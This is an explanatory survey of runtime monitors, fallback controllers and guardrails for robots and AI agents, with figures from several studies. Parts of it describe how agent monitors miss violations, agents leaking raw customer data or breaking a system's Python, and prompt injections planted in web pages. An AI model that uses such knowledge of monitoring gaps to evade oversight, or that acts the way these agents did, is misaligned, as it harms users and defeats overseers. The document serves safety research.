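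The remaining approach is to make the model accurate only where decisions depend on it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, because better analysis cannot improve the horizon bound, progress has to come from changing what the model learns to predict. The game-playing program MuZero plans with a model that predicts rewards and good moves without reconstructing what it observes.

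A model that only has to be accurate about reward needs much less detail, but it may omit facts that matter for safety, as the heating-bill simulation could omit the pressure valve. A model for oversight would have to be accurate about harm instead, so someone would have to specify the harm before training. It would also have to be accurate for the plans the agent is likely to propose.

Jiang and colleagues' results support this last point. Adding 1,000 recordings of the original robot policy to the model's 1,500 training recordings raised average success from 75.8% to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 of the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. Recording the improved policy requires running it outside the model, so an overseer that relies on such recordings must let the agent try some plans before it can forecast them well.

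## Detecting a wrong model in time and falling back

Guaranteed Safe AI pairs its world model with a runtime monitor and a trusted backup, in case the model is wrong. Several other designs combine the two strategies in this way but differ in how they detect a wrong model and keep a fallback available.

A single demand reading above 820 MW could refute the model of the city's power grid, because the model ruled out demand that high. A model that gives probabilities is harder to refute, since unlikely events happen even when the model is right.

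### Betting against the model

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, test such models by betting against them. The method resembles the conformal test for drift, but it checks whether the data are still consistent with the model rather than whether the data have changed. The model gives a range of probabilities for each possible next state instead of a single probability. Models learned from limited data are almost never exactly right, so a test of exact probabilities would reject nearly all of them with enough data.

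The monitor starts with a wealth of $W_0 = 1$. Before each step it stakes everything on a bet that multiplies its wealth by $m(x)$ if the next state is $x$. The bet is *fair* if

$$\sum_x p(x)\,m(x) \le 1$$

for every distribution $p$ that the model allows. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

If the model is right, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$, as in the conformal test. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20. The guarantee holds even if the real probabilities change from step to step, as long as they stay within the allowed ranges. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that for any monitor with the same guarantee, some betting monitor raises its alarm at least as early.

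Their running example is an agent on a line of cells, in a wind that the model omits. When the agent tries to move right, the model allows a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and a failed move takes the agent one cell to the left. The wind raises the real probability to 0.95. The best fair bet divides the real probability of each outcome by the closest one the model allows. It multiplies the monitor's wealth by $0.95/0.85 \approx 1.12$ after a success and by $0.05/0.15 \approx 0.33$ after a failure. The average gain in log wealth per move is

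$$0.95\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.85} + 0.05\,\log\frac{0.05}{0.15} \approx 0.051.$$

Since $\log 20$ is about 3.0, the alarm takes about 59 moves. By then the agent is 53 cells to the right on average, about 12 more than the maximum average of 41 that the model allows.

The logarithm matters because each bet multiplies wealth. A bet that pays $1/0.85$ after a success and nothing after a failure is also fair, and it multiplies wealth by 1.12 on average, but it loses everything the first time a move fails.

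The delay depends heavily on luck. Even if every move succeeds, the monitor needs 27 moves to reach 20, and each failure takes about ten successes to offset. More than half of runs end in an alarm within 49 moves, but one in ten still has no alarm after 104.

One might expect small model errors to be less of a problem, but on this line they let the agent stray further before the alarm:

| Real success probability | Moves until the alarm | Cells beyond what the model allows |
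|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 19 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 275 | 27 |
| 0.87 | 1,840 | 73 |

Halving the gap between the real probability and the allowed range halves the extra distance per move, but the alarm then takes more than four times as many moves to go off. This delay is a problem only where deviations add up. If a controller keeps steering the agent back to a target cell, a small model error causes a small, steady deviation, and the monitor can take as long as it needs. Correcting measured errors in the ordinary way can therefore allow more time to test the model.

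These figures also assume that the wind is blowing from the start. If the real success probability is 0.75 at first, the same bet loses about 17% of the monitor's wealth per move. After 100 moves like this, the monitor would need almost 380 extra moves to make up the loss once the wind picks up. Restarting the wealth from 1, as in the conformal test, avoids this but requires a higher threshold. A threshold of 10,000 keeps false alarms at least 10,000 moves apart on average, but the alarm then comes after about 170 moves in the wind, when the agent is already 34 cells too far.

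### What the monitor looks at

The best bet requires the real probabilities, which the monitor has to learn from past moves. How fast it learns depends on the information it uses. Kurečka and colleagues compared several choices on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that tries to move left 90% of the time. A monitor that knew the wind in advance needed about 130 steps. One that used the agent's coordinates needed about 350. One that estimated each cell and action separately needed about 2,100, because it had to relearn the same wind in every cell.

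A fourth monitor combined everything into one score for how well the outcomes matched the predictions. It needed about 1,200 steps, and it can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the agent tries to move left and right equally often, and in the wind, moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. The average is 75%, the middle of the model's range for both directions. The pooled score therefore looks perfect no matter how much data it includes, even though the wind carries the agent 40 cells to the right in every 100 moves.

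The full experiments covered 925 monitoring instances in 23 environments, of which 18 were standard test systems, such as communication protocols, and five were windy lines and grids. Each instance had 300 runs of 10,000 steps. Whenever the model was right, the monitors raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. To measure missed errors, Kurečka and colleagues looked only at runs in which a monitor that knew the real probabilities had raised an alarm. Their own monitor, which spreads its wealth over 300 betting rules, missed 5.0% of these. A pooled-score monitor missed 15.8%, and one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%.

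In the windy environments, giving the new monitor the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of errors it detected. But this worked because someone had guessed that position mattered. If the wind blew only at night, the monitor would need the time of day as an input.

### Prediction errors as alarms

Many learned world models predict a single outcome without a range of probabilities, so there are no odds to bet against. An overseer can still measure how wrong the predictions are. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, do this with DreamerV3, a method that trains a robot's controller partly inside a learned world model. Engineers usually discard the world model after training. Domberg and Schildbach keep it running, let it predict the next 16 steps, and compare the predictions with the measurements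 once those steps have passed:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \left|\hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\right|.$$

The researchers trained a 600-gram quadcopter to fly from corner to corner of a one-metre square. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force pushed the drone, then rose above 0.5. They then flew a real drone and hit it with a broomstick. The error fluctuated more than in simulation, partly because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one, but the blow still produced a clear peak. In both tests, the error returned to its earlier level once the drone regained its balance.

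Some of their other simulations are less encouraging. In one, a robot arm was holding a ball in place when its elbow joint suddenly began turning three times as far for the same command. The error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had already reached 1.5 earlier in the run, when the arm picked up the ball as intended. A threshold high enough to ignore the pick-up would have missed the fault. The fault was obvious in the elbow's speed alone, and Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring variables separately or in small groups. In other tests, the overall error did not rise above the noise.

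Domberg and Schildbach also increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure. The figure soon dropped to its knees, and the prediction error rose each time it fell, which is too late to prevent a fall. They stress that one cannot tell from a prediction error what is wrong or whether it is dangerous. Their method also has no bound on false alarms, unlike the betting monitor.

### The timing condition

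An alarm is useful only while the overseer can still do something about the problem. A *recoverable state* is one from which a trusted backup can still bring the system to safety. If a deviation starts at time zero, the overseer needs

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}} < T_{\text{leave}},$$

where $T_{\text{detect}}$ is the detection delay, $T_{\text{respond}}$ is the time the backup needs to take effect, and $T_{\text{leave}}$ is the time until the system leaves the recoverable states.

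Suppose the windy line has a cliff beyond cell 67, from which the agent cannot return, and the backup needs 10 moves to take over. According to the model, an agent that keeps moving right needs at least 96 moves on average to get that far. In the wind it needs about 74. The alarm takes 59 moves on average, so the backup takes effect at move 69, just in time. But in about three runs out of ten, the alarm comes at move 71 or later and the agent goes over the cliff. An overseer should check the condition for slow alarms as well as for the average one.

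Process engineers call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does nothing. If the hot-water tank's heater sticks at full power and nobody showers, the water warms by 12 °C per hour. If we take 80 °C as dangerous, water that starts at 60 °C reaches that temperature in 100 minutes.

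A common rule of thumb is to respond within half of the process safety time, which here allows 50 minutes. In a briefing note, InstMC, a British engineering institute, asks what this rule is based on. It counts the time from when the reading passes the alarm threshold, because nobody may know when the fault began. With a threshold of 65 °C, 75 minutes remain, and the rule allows about 37. A person who reads the logs once a day would respond too late by either count.

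If neither the alarm nor the response can be any faster, the overseer has to keep the system further inside the recoverable states.

### Keeping a way back

The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, does this with two controllers. An advanced controller, perhaps a neural network that nobody can verify, normally runs the system. A decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller before the system can leave the recoverable states. Crenshaw (2008) writes in a dissertation on the method that the system keeps the safety of the simpler controller and gains the features of the advanced one.

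Take a car that approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. A decision module that looked only a tenth of a second ahead would let the car get within 2 metres of the wall before it objected. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, make this point about any system with inertia. The module has to keep

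$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

at or above zero, where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the braking rate.

Few systems have such a simple formula, and it can be very hard to verify a backup controller for every state in advance. Mehmood and colleagues instead verify one escape plan at a time while the system runs. At every step of their *black-box Simplex* design:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
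2. A backup controller, which may also be unverified, adds further commands that should bring the system to a state where it can stay safe forever, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The decision module checks the whole sequence with a model, including every disturbance that the model allows. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored plan.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

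If the new sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan. It therefore stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as the first stored plan was safe and the module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every new sequence would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if it always leaves a way back and the other two parts work ideally.

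Black-box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16 fighters that fly towards each other from the edge of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With black-box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone diverted the aircraft much further than necessary and kept them at least 5,342 feet apart.

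The largest test had 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, and the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. Building a table of all recoverable states is infeasible even for twelve variables, but the decision module doesn't need one because it checks only one plan from one starting state. Speed could still be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. In those two seconds, one processor could simulate 110 seconds ahead for a single aircraft but only about 7 seconds ahead for all 15.

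The F-16 tests show that the design can cope with bad controllers, but not that it can cope with a bad model, because the decision module checked its plans with the same equations that simulated the aircraft's motion. Mehmood and colleagues did allow for sensor errors and disturbances with a group of seven ground robots, and computing all the positions the robots might reach took about 2 milliseconds.

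### Safety filters and short horizons

Simplex is one kind of *safety filter*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that these filters share: a fallback policy, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, and a rule for intervening. For the car, the fallback is to brake, the monitor computes $V$, and the intervention replaces the driver's command. Some filters switch to the fallback at the last moment, which restricts the controller least but can make the motion jerky. Others change each command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe.

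The general form of $V$ is

$$V(x) = \sup_{u}\, \min_{\tau \ge 0}\; l\big(x(\tau)\big),$$

where $l$ measures the distance to failure, $x(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ and $u$ is any sequence of commands. $V$ is thus the smallest distance to failure that the system will ever reach under the best possible control. If it is negative, no control can prevent the failure.

A filter can often avoid computing $V$ for every state. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes predictive safety filters, which plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Each plan must end in a set of states where a simple local controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. When the fallback is to brake, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires a horizon longer than the stopping time. For the car this is 4 seconds, or 40 steps of a tenth of a second.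 With a one-step error of 0.001, the predicted probability of a violation can be off by at most 4 percentage points over 40 steps, compared with 63 over 1,000 steps.

A short horizon limits the error in each forecast, but the filter makes a new forecast at every step, so the model must stay accurate for as long as the system runs. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a filter's guarantee is limited by its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its safe set.

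Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 67 metres to stop. At a distance of 50 metres, the filter still calculates a margin of 10 metres, although the car is already certain to hit the wall. A monitor that compares predictions with measurements would have raised no alarm by then, because at a steady speed the model correctly predicts everything the monitor measures. The first prediction error appears when the car brakes. An overseer therefore has good reason to test the fallback while there is still room to stop, for example by braking lightly now and then.

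Someone also has to find a safe set of states for the plans to end in. This is easy for a car that can stop, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) still describes safety for general nonlinear systems with many variables as an open problem.

### When the judge needs time to think

A robot may see something strange but harmless, so falling back at every alarm would be wasteful. A large language model can judge whether the strange thing matters, but it may take seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that keeps the robot able to either continue or fall back while it waits for the answer.

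A small, fast model first turns a description of what the robot sees into a list of numbers and compares it with records of normal operation. If the scene is less familiar than 95% of the records, the system raises an alarm and asks a larger language model what to do. Meanwhile, the robot's controller uses a model of the robot's motion to plan several escape routes. The routes share a first stretch that lasts as long as the language model may need to answer. The robot follows this stretch while it waits, which usually slows it down, and can still take any of the routes when the answer arrives.

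Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 delivery drone flights. In each flight, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time and the language model took 1.5 seconds to choose a landing site. The drone could fly at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction, so it could travel more than 2 metres while the model was choosing.

| Planning method | Flights that reached the chosen site |
|---|---|
| AESOP | 100% |
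| Escape routes planned in advance, but no allowance for the delay | 23% |
| No escape route until the answer arrived | 15% |

The drone in the middle row always had escape routes, but it kept flying towards its goal while it waited for an answer, and by the time the answer came, the chosen site was often out of reach. An overseer that doesn't account for its own response time can therefore lose most of the benefit of a fallback.

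The 100% is unsurprising, because AESOP's design guarantees that the drone reaches the chosen site if AESOP's model of the drone is accurate and the language model's answer arrives on time. When measured from the drone's own computer, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9, both far longer than the 1.5 seconds in the simulation. (Both models are now very old.) Sinha and colleagues leave open what should happen if the answer comes too late. A default plan, like the one that black-box Simplex stores, would cover that case.

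The result also doesn't measure whether the language model made the right choice. In a separate test with written descriptions of what an air taxi might encounter, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones. An overseer that relied on it would have let the flight continue in the other 11% of dangerous cases.

Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. It went to a blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and hovered in a holding area when both were occupied. A keyboard on the ground, new to the drone, triggered the fast alarm, but the language model correctly decided that the drone could land as planned.

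### When no fallback helps

If the first wrong step does irreversible harm, $T_{\text{leave}}$ is zero and no monitor can meet the timing condition. A betting monitor can raise an alarm after a single event if the model gave that event a low enough probability. For example, if the model gives an outcome a probability of at most 1%, a fair bet on it can multiply the monitor's wealth by 100 at once, well above an alarm threshold of 20. But this alarm comes only after the outcome has happened. The overseer has to block such an action beforehand, and it can rely only on the model's forecast or on a rule that forbids the action outright. Sometimes engineers can make the step reversible, for instance by holding an order for an hour before carrying it out.

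Other systems have no safe state to return to. Domberg and Schildbach suggest an emergency stop as one response to a large prediction error. This suits a robot arm, but a quadcopter that stops its motors in the air will crash. The F-16s' first stored plan is to fly in circles forever, but they can only do so until they run out of fuel. Mehmood and colleagues describe circling as a way to give people time to intervene, which is often the most a fallback can do. Similarly, cutting a city's power protects the line from overheating but leaves the hospitals on emergency generators.

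The error that triggers the alarm may also disable the fallback. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design deals with faulty software, whereas a physical failure can change how the system responds and stop the verified backup from working. The windy line has the same problem. According to the model, an agent that turns back after reaching cell 54 gets home in at most 180 moves on average. But the wind that carried it too far also blows against it on the way back, so its moves to the left succeed only 55% of the time and the return takes about 540 moves. If the wind shifted the probabilities by 0.25 instead of 0.2, moves to the left would succeed half the time, and the agent would on average make no progress towards home.

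## Checks on AI agents: judging the current action or forecasting its consequences

An AI agent working on someone's computer can send an email, publish a report or delete a folder. A backup controller can't unsend an email, so an overseer has to check such actions before the agent carries them out. Developers call a program that does this a *guardrail*. A *reactive guardrail* judges a proposed action from the current state alone, while a *predictive guardrail* forecasts the action's consequences and judges it by them.

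Forecasts should help most with harms that can't be seen in any single step. *SafetyDrift* gives the example of an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves a working file and sends the team a message through an outside email service. Every step is a normal part of the job, but the message contains raw customer data, so the agent has leaked it.

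### Checking the current step

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested reactive guardrails on agents that operate a desktop computer. Their guardrail works as follows:

1. The agent proposes its next action, such as a click or some typing.
2. The guardrail, a general-purpose AI model with written instructions, receives the user's request, a screenshot, a text description of the interface and the proposed action.
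3. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated to the request, or unsafe.
4. An allowed action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent gets a short explanation and proposes something else. After three rejected proposals in the same state, the run ends.

Even this guardrail has to make some predictions, because an action counts as unsafe if it would cause a serious side effect that the task doesn't require. To judge a click on "Clear all", for example, it has to predict what the click will do, but nothing beyond that step.

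The best guardrail used Gemini 3 Pro Preview and agreed with human annotators on 79.9% of 324 actions. It classified all 49 steps from ordinary tasks correctly. On 58 steps from tasks with an added hazard, it was right half the time. Answering "allowed" every time would have scored 53% on those steps.

The hazards came from 45 tasks in which the request was harmless but the computer contained a trap. In one, the user wants to clear the YouTube entries from a browser history that also contains sites to keep. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the guardrail, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and two runs ended early. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that was safe without it.

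Lack of foresight explains little of this poor result. Deleting the wrong history causes harm immediately, and the annotators recognised unsafe steps from the same information the guardrail had. Both AI models are now old, and a newer one might detect more unsafe steps.

### Checking where a step leads

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that a reactive guardrail would probably let through. An agent has to run a project that needs a different version of Python, and it changes the version the operating system uses. The project now runs, so the step looks like progress. But the package manager and other important services depended on the old version and stop working, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. The agent should have created a separate Python environment for the project, though the request did not specify this.

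SafePred tries to catch such cases with a world model. Before the agent starts, a language model turns written safety guidelines into a list of rules, merges duplicates and adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal. The world model is also a language model. For each proposed action, it receives the rules, the request, the agent's plan, its last few steps and the current interface. It describes in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example whether it creates an obstacle or cannot be undone. It also lists the rules that these outcomes would break, and SafePred derives a risk score from the list. If the score is above 0.7, SafePred blocks the action and gives the agent an explanation, and the agent revises both its next action and its plan.

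The long-term forecast is a single judgement that does not simulate the steps in between. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because step-by-step forecasts become less accurate as they go on, and because an attacker can interfere at any step. In one of their cases, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the password prompt. SafePred blocked the action, and the agent waited for the user to type the real password.

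SafePred was compared with *HarmonyGuard*, a reactive guardrail that also checks actions against written rules and gives feedback. Both guardrails used the language model Qwen3-Max, and the agent was always GPT-4o, now a very old model. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, with the share of tasks it completed in brackets.

| | Short-term risks, websites (84 tasks) | Short-term risks, desktop (56 tasks) | Long-term risks, desktop (44 tasks) |
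|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 55% (63%) | 82% (21%) | 93% (23%) |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 89% (62%) | 91% (16%) | 93% (18%) |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% (76%) | 93% (38%) | 93% (7%) |
| SafePred | 98% (98%) | 98% (43%) | 100% (25%) |

The bottom-right completion rate differs from the published one. Chen and colleagues report 35%, but that is the score for all 100 desktop tasks, and their other figures imply 11 of 44, or 25%.

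SafePred did well on short-term risks, which were mostly instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page or document to divert the agent. Its lead over HarmonyGuard was small in following rules but large in completing tasks on websites, which suggests that good advice on how to continue mattered at least as much as forecasting consequences. When both labeled single steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

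There is much less evidence on long-term risks, even though they are the reason for building a predictive guardrail. The agent broke a rule in only three of the 44 tasks without a guardrail, in three with HarmonyGuard, and in none with SafePred. If SafePred had no effect, all three failures would still occur in the unguarded runs by chance about one time in eight. A general safety warning in the prompt also prevented all three failures, but the agent then completed only one task.

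Several of these tasks also don't test foresight. In one group, the agent has to avoid sending out secret keys or a confidential spreadsheet, and the harm would happen in a single step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks hardly cover delayed harm. They see the two kinds of guardrail as complementary.

### More forecasting, unsteady gains

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much influence forecasts had on an agent's actions. In one setting, the agent worked without forecasts. In another, it could query a world model about a planned action but didn't have to follow the forecast. In the strictest setting, a gate similar to SafePred forecast the effects of proposed actions and blocked the risky ones. The same language model normally served as both agent and world model.

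The experiments used two environments. *HarnessAudit* consists of office workflows with rules about which tools, files and information the agent may use, and it scores adherence to these rules from 0 to 100. *IS-Bench* consists of simulated household tasks, and its score is the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

| | Office: no forecast | Office: optional | Office: gate | Household: no forecast | Household: optional | Household: gate |
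|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

The gate improved adherence for all four models in the office tasks, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but only for Gemini-3.7-Flash in the household tasks. Optional forecasts helped little in either environment. Agents in the office tasks consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but they turned an unsafe action into a safe one at most 20% of the time.

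The household scores seem noisy. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model there, yet it scored 5.5 points lower when it had the option. Unless having the option changed its behaviour, differences of this size can arise by chance. Gemini's 12.6-point gain is harder to attribute to chance.

Averaged over the models, the gate also increased the number of tokens per task 6.31-fold in the office and 3.15-fold in the household. It sometimes lowered task completion too. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion score for office tasks, for example, fell from 85.7 to 77.3. An operator would therefore pay for several times as many tokens to get a safety gain that depends on the model and the kind of work.

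Zhao and colleagues next tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven models recorded runs and asked them to predict whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The later actions were up to five steps ahead in the office tasks and up to two in the household tasks. For several models, *recall*, the share of real violations that the models predicted, dropped sharply after the first step, while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions break a rule, a model that never predicts a violation is 95% accurate.

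Some decline is unsurprising, since a world model's errors compound. But to predict whether the agent's fourth action from now will break a rule, a model also has to predict what the agent will choose to do, and that choice may have nothing to do with the current action. A guardrail that checks every action can wait to check the fourth, so it needs to look ahead only where the later check would come too late, as with the Python upgrade. Low recall several steps ahead is therefore a smaller problem for such a guardrail than it first appears.

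### What the forecast contributes

The gate produces a verdict, which determines whether the action goes ahead, and an explanation, which the agent can use to find a better action. To test whether agents use the content of the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the explanations in several ways. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised adherence from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered the completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the same change lowered both.

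Zhao and colleagues take results like Qwen's as evidence that safety can improve even when agents don't use a forecast faithfully. However, the gate still had the world model's original verdict in these tests. Blocking risky actions was therefore enough to keep Qwen's safety gain, and the explanation mainly helped the agent finish its work.

Another test also reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions the world model classified as safe and allowed those it classified as risky. Adherence rose to 90.1 for Qwen and 100 for Gemini, while their completion scores fell to 13.7 and 4.7. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so an adherence score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

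None of these settings included a reactive gate, so they cannot show whether forecasting leads to better verdicts than checking the current step. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *JANUS*. They trained one model to summarise what is likely to happen next, then use that summary to judge the run so far. Training rewarded a summary for matching what happened later and for leading to the right judgement.

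On LPS-Bench, a benchmark of risky plans for computer-use agents, harmful attempts succeeded 84.2% of the time without a guardrail, 32.3% with the best existing guardrail tested, and 7.5% with the new guardrail, which forecasts consequences. A version of the new guardrail without forecasting let through 21.1%, so forecasting accounts for a little over half of the improvement over the best existing guardrail. Forecasting also reduced needless interference. On another benchmark, agents completed 68.0% of harmless tasks with the full guardrail and 52.6% with the version that did not forecast.

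Giving the guardrail a summary of the real future instead of its own forecast lowered the 7.5% figure only to 5.3%, so better forecasts could add little more on this benchmark. The guardrail may do less well on real work, because its designers ran the tests themselves and its 75,180 training examples came from simulated runs that GPT-5.5 had labelled. Still, the result is serious evidence against Zhao and colleagues' scepticism. A model trained to forecast risk can apparently use forecasts much better than a general model that is only prompted.

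Zhao and colleagues also report evidence against checking one step at a time. They replaced the forecast with a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment where the gate could try each action and check the result against the safety rules. With the true result of each step, adherence was 84.7 for Qwen and 73.8 for GLM, both slightly lower than with forecasts. But for Gemini it was 82.4, ten points higher than with forecasts, and its completion score also rose slightly.

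The Gemini result shows that accurate feedback can matter a lot. But violations remained with all three models, even though the gate had accurate information about what each action would do. The sandbox's checks may have missed some of them. Others can occur when an agent takes a safe step and then ignores what made it safe, which no test of that step can reveal.

A gate can block an action as unsafe and then allow it while the hazard remains. In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation offered no way to do so, and the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model's output still included the live strip but described the hazard as "manageable via pouring technique" and rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The gate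 allowed the agent to pour, and the run failed its safety check.

### Looking up the risk in a table

Forecasting every step with a language model is slow and expensive. SafetyDrift's monitor and ProbGuard (formerly Pro2Guard) instead look up the risk in a table prepared beforehand. Both tables come from a *Markov model*, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. These probabilities are based on how often each state follows another in recorded runs.

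*SafetyDrift* tracks the most sensitive data that the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn each of the 60 combinations into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. If $P$ is the table of one-step probabilities, the chance of a violation within $h$ steps from level $i$ is the entry

$$\left[P^h\right]_{i,\,\text{violated}}.$$

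From the mild level, an agent has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, about 24% within two steps and 46% within five. These are averages, and the risk varies widely by type of task. In research and communication tasks, the chance of a violation within five steps is 85%, while in coding and system administration it is below 5% whatever level the agent starts from. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each category of task.

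In 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised a false alarm in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and raised a false alarm in 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing that model the last three actions raised detection to 57.9% and false alarms to 47.1%.

Knowing the task category may explain nearly all of forecasting's apparent advantage in these figures. Over all 357 recorded runs, the agent violated safety in every communication task and in 80% of data-handling tasks, but in under 5% of the others. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began, and no other tasks, would catch 97% of the violations, with false alarms in 12% of the safe runs. The language-model judges did not have these statistics.

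The coarse states also limit what the monitor can detect. It records that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the sensitive parts first, so some of the "violations" in communication tasks may have been harmless. The monitor can also miss harm, because every rule that raises the level above safe requires the agent to have read internal or more sensitive data. The Python upgrade involves no such data, so the monitor would rate it safe even though it wrecks the system.

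Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, let engineers choose the states for each domain. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no facts describe its situation: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed. ProbGuard estimates the chance of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ as

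$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times this happened in the recorded runs, $n_i$ the number of recorded moves out of state $i$, and $k_i$ the number of states that could possibly follow. The added 1 keeps a possible event from getting a probability of zero merely because nobody has recorded it. With 20 recorded moves and four possible next states, an event that never occurred gets a probability of 1/24, or about 4%.

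ProbGuard then works out the probability of staying safe from each state and intervenes when it is below a threshold. It can stop the agent, or warn it and let it reconsider. With a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs per 100 completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 68 |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% | 60 |
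| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% | 52 |
| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% | 26 |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 25 |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% | 29 |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would leave the last column at 68, so the forecasts are better than chance. The strictest stopping rule is nearly useless, because the agent then completes only a tenth of its tasks. Warning the agent is much better if some unsafe runs are tolerable. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared ProbGuard with a reactive rule system only on efficiency, finding that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens, so the table does not show whether a reactive check would have been as safe.

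ProbGuard also monitored a simulated self-driving car. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms and gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. The warnings came up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but in three scenarios they came less than a second ahead, and one of these came only a hundredth of a second ahead, too late to do anything. Raising the threshold to 70% gave more than 13 seconds of warning in six of the seven scenarios, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

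Computing the probability from scratch took 430 milliseconds per decision, while looking it up took 5 to 28 milliseconds with up to 16 states. However, each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states.

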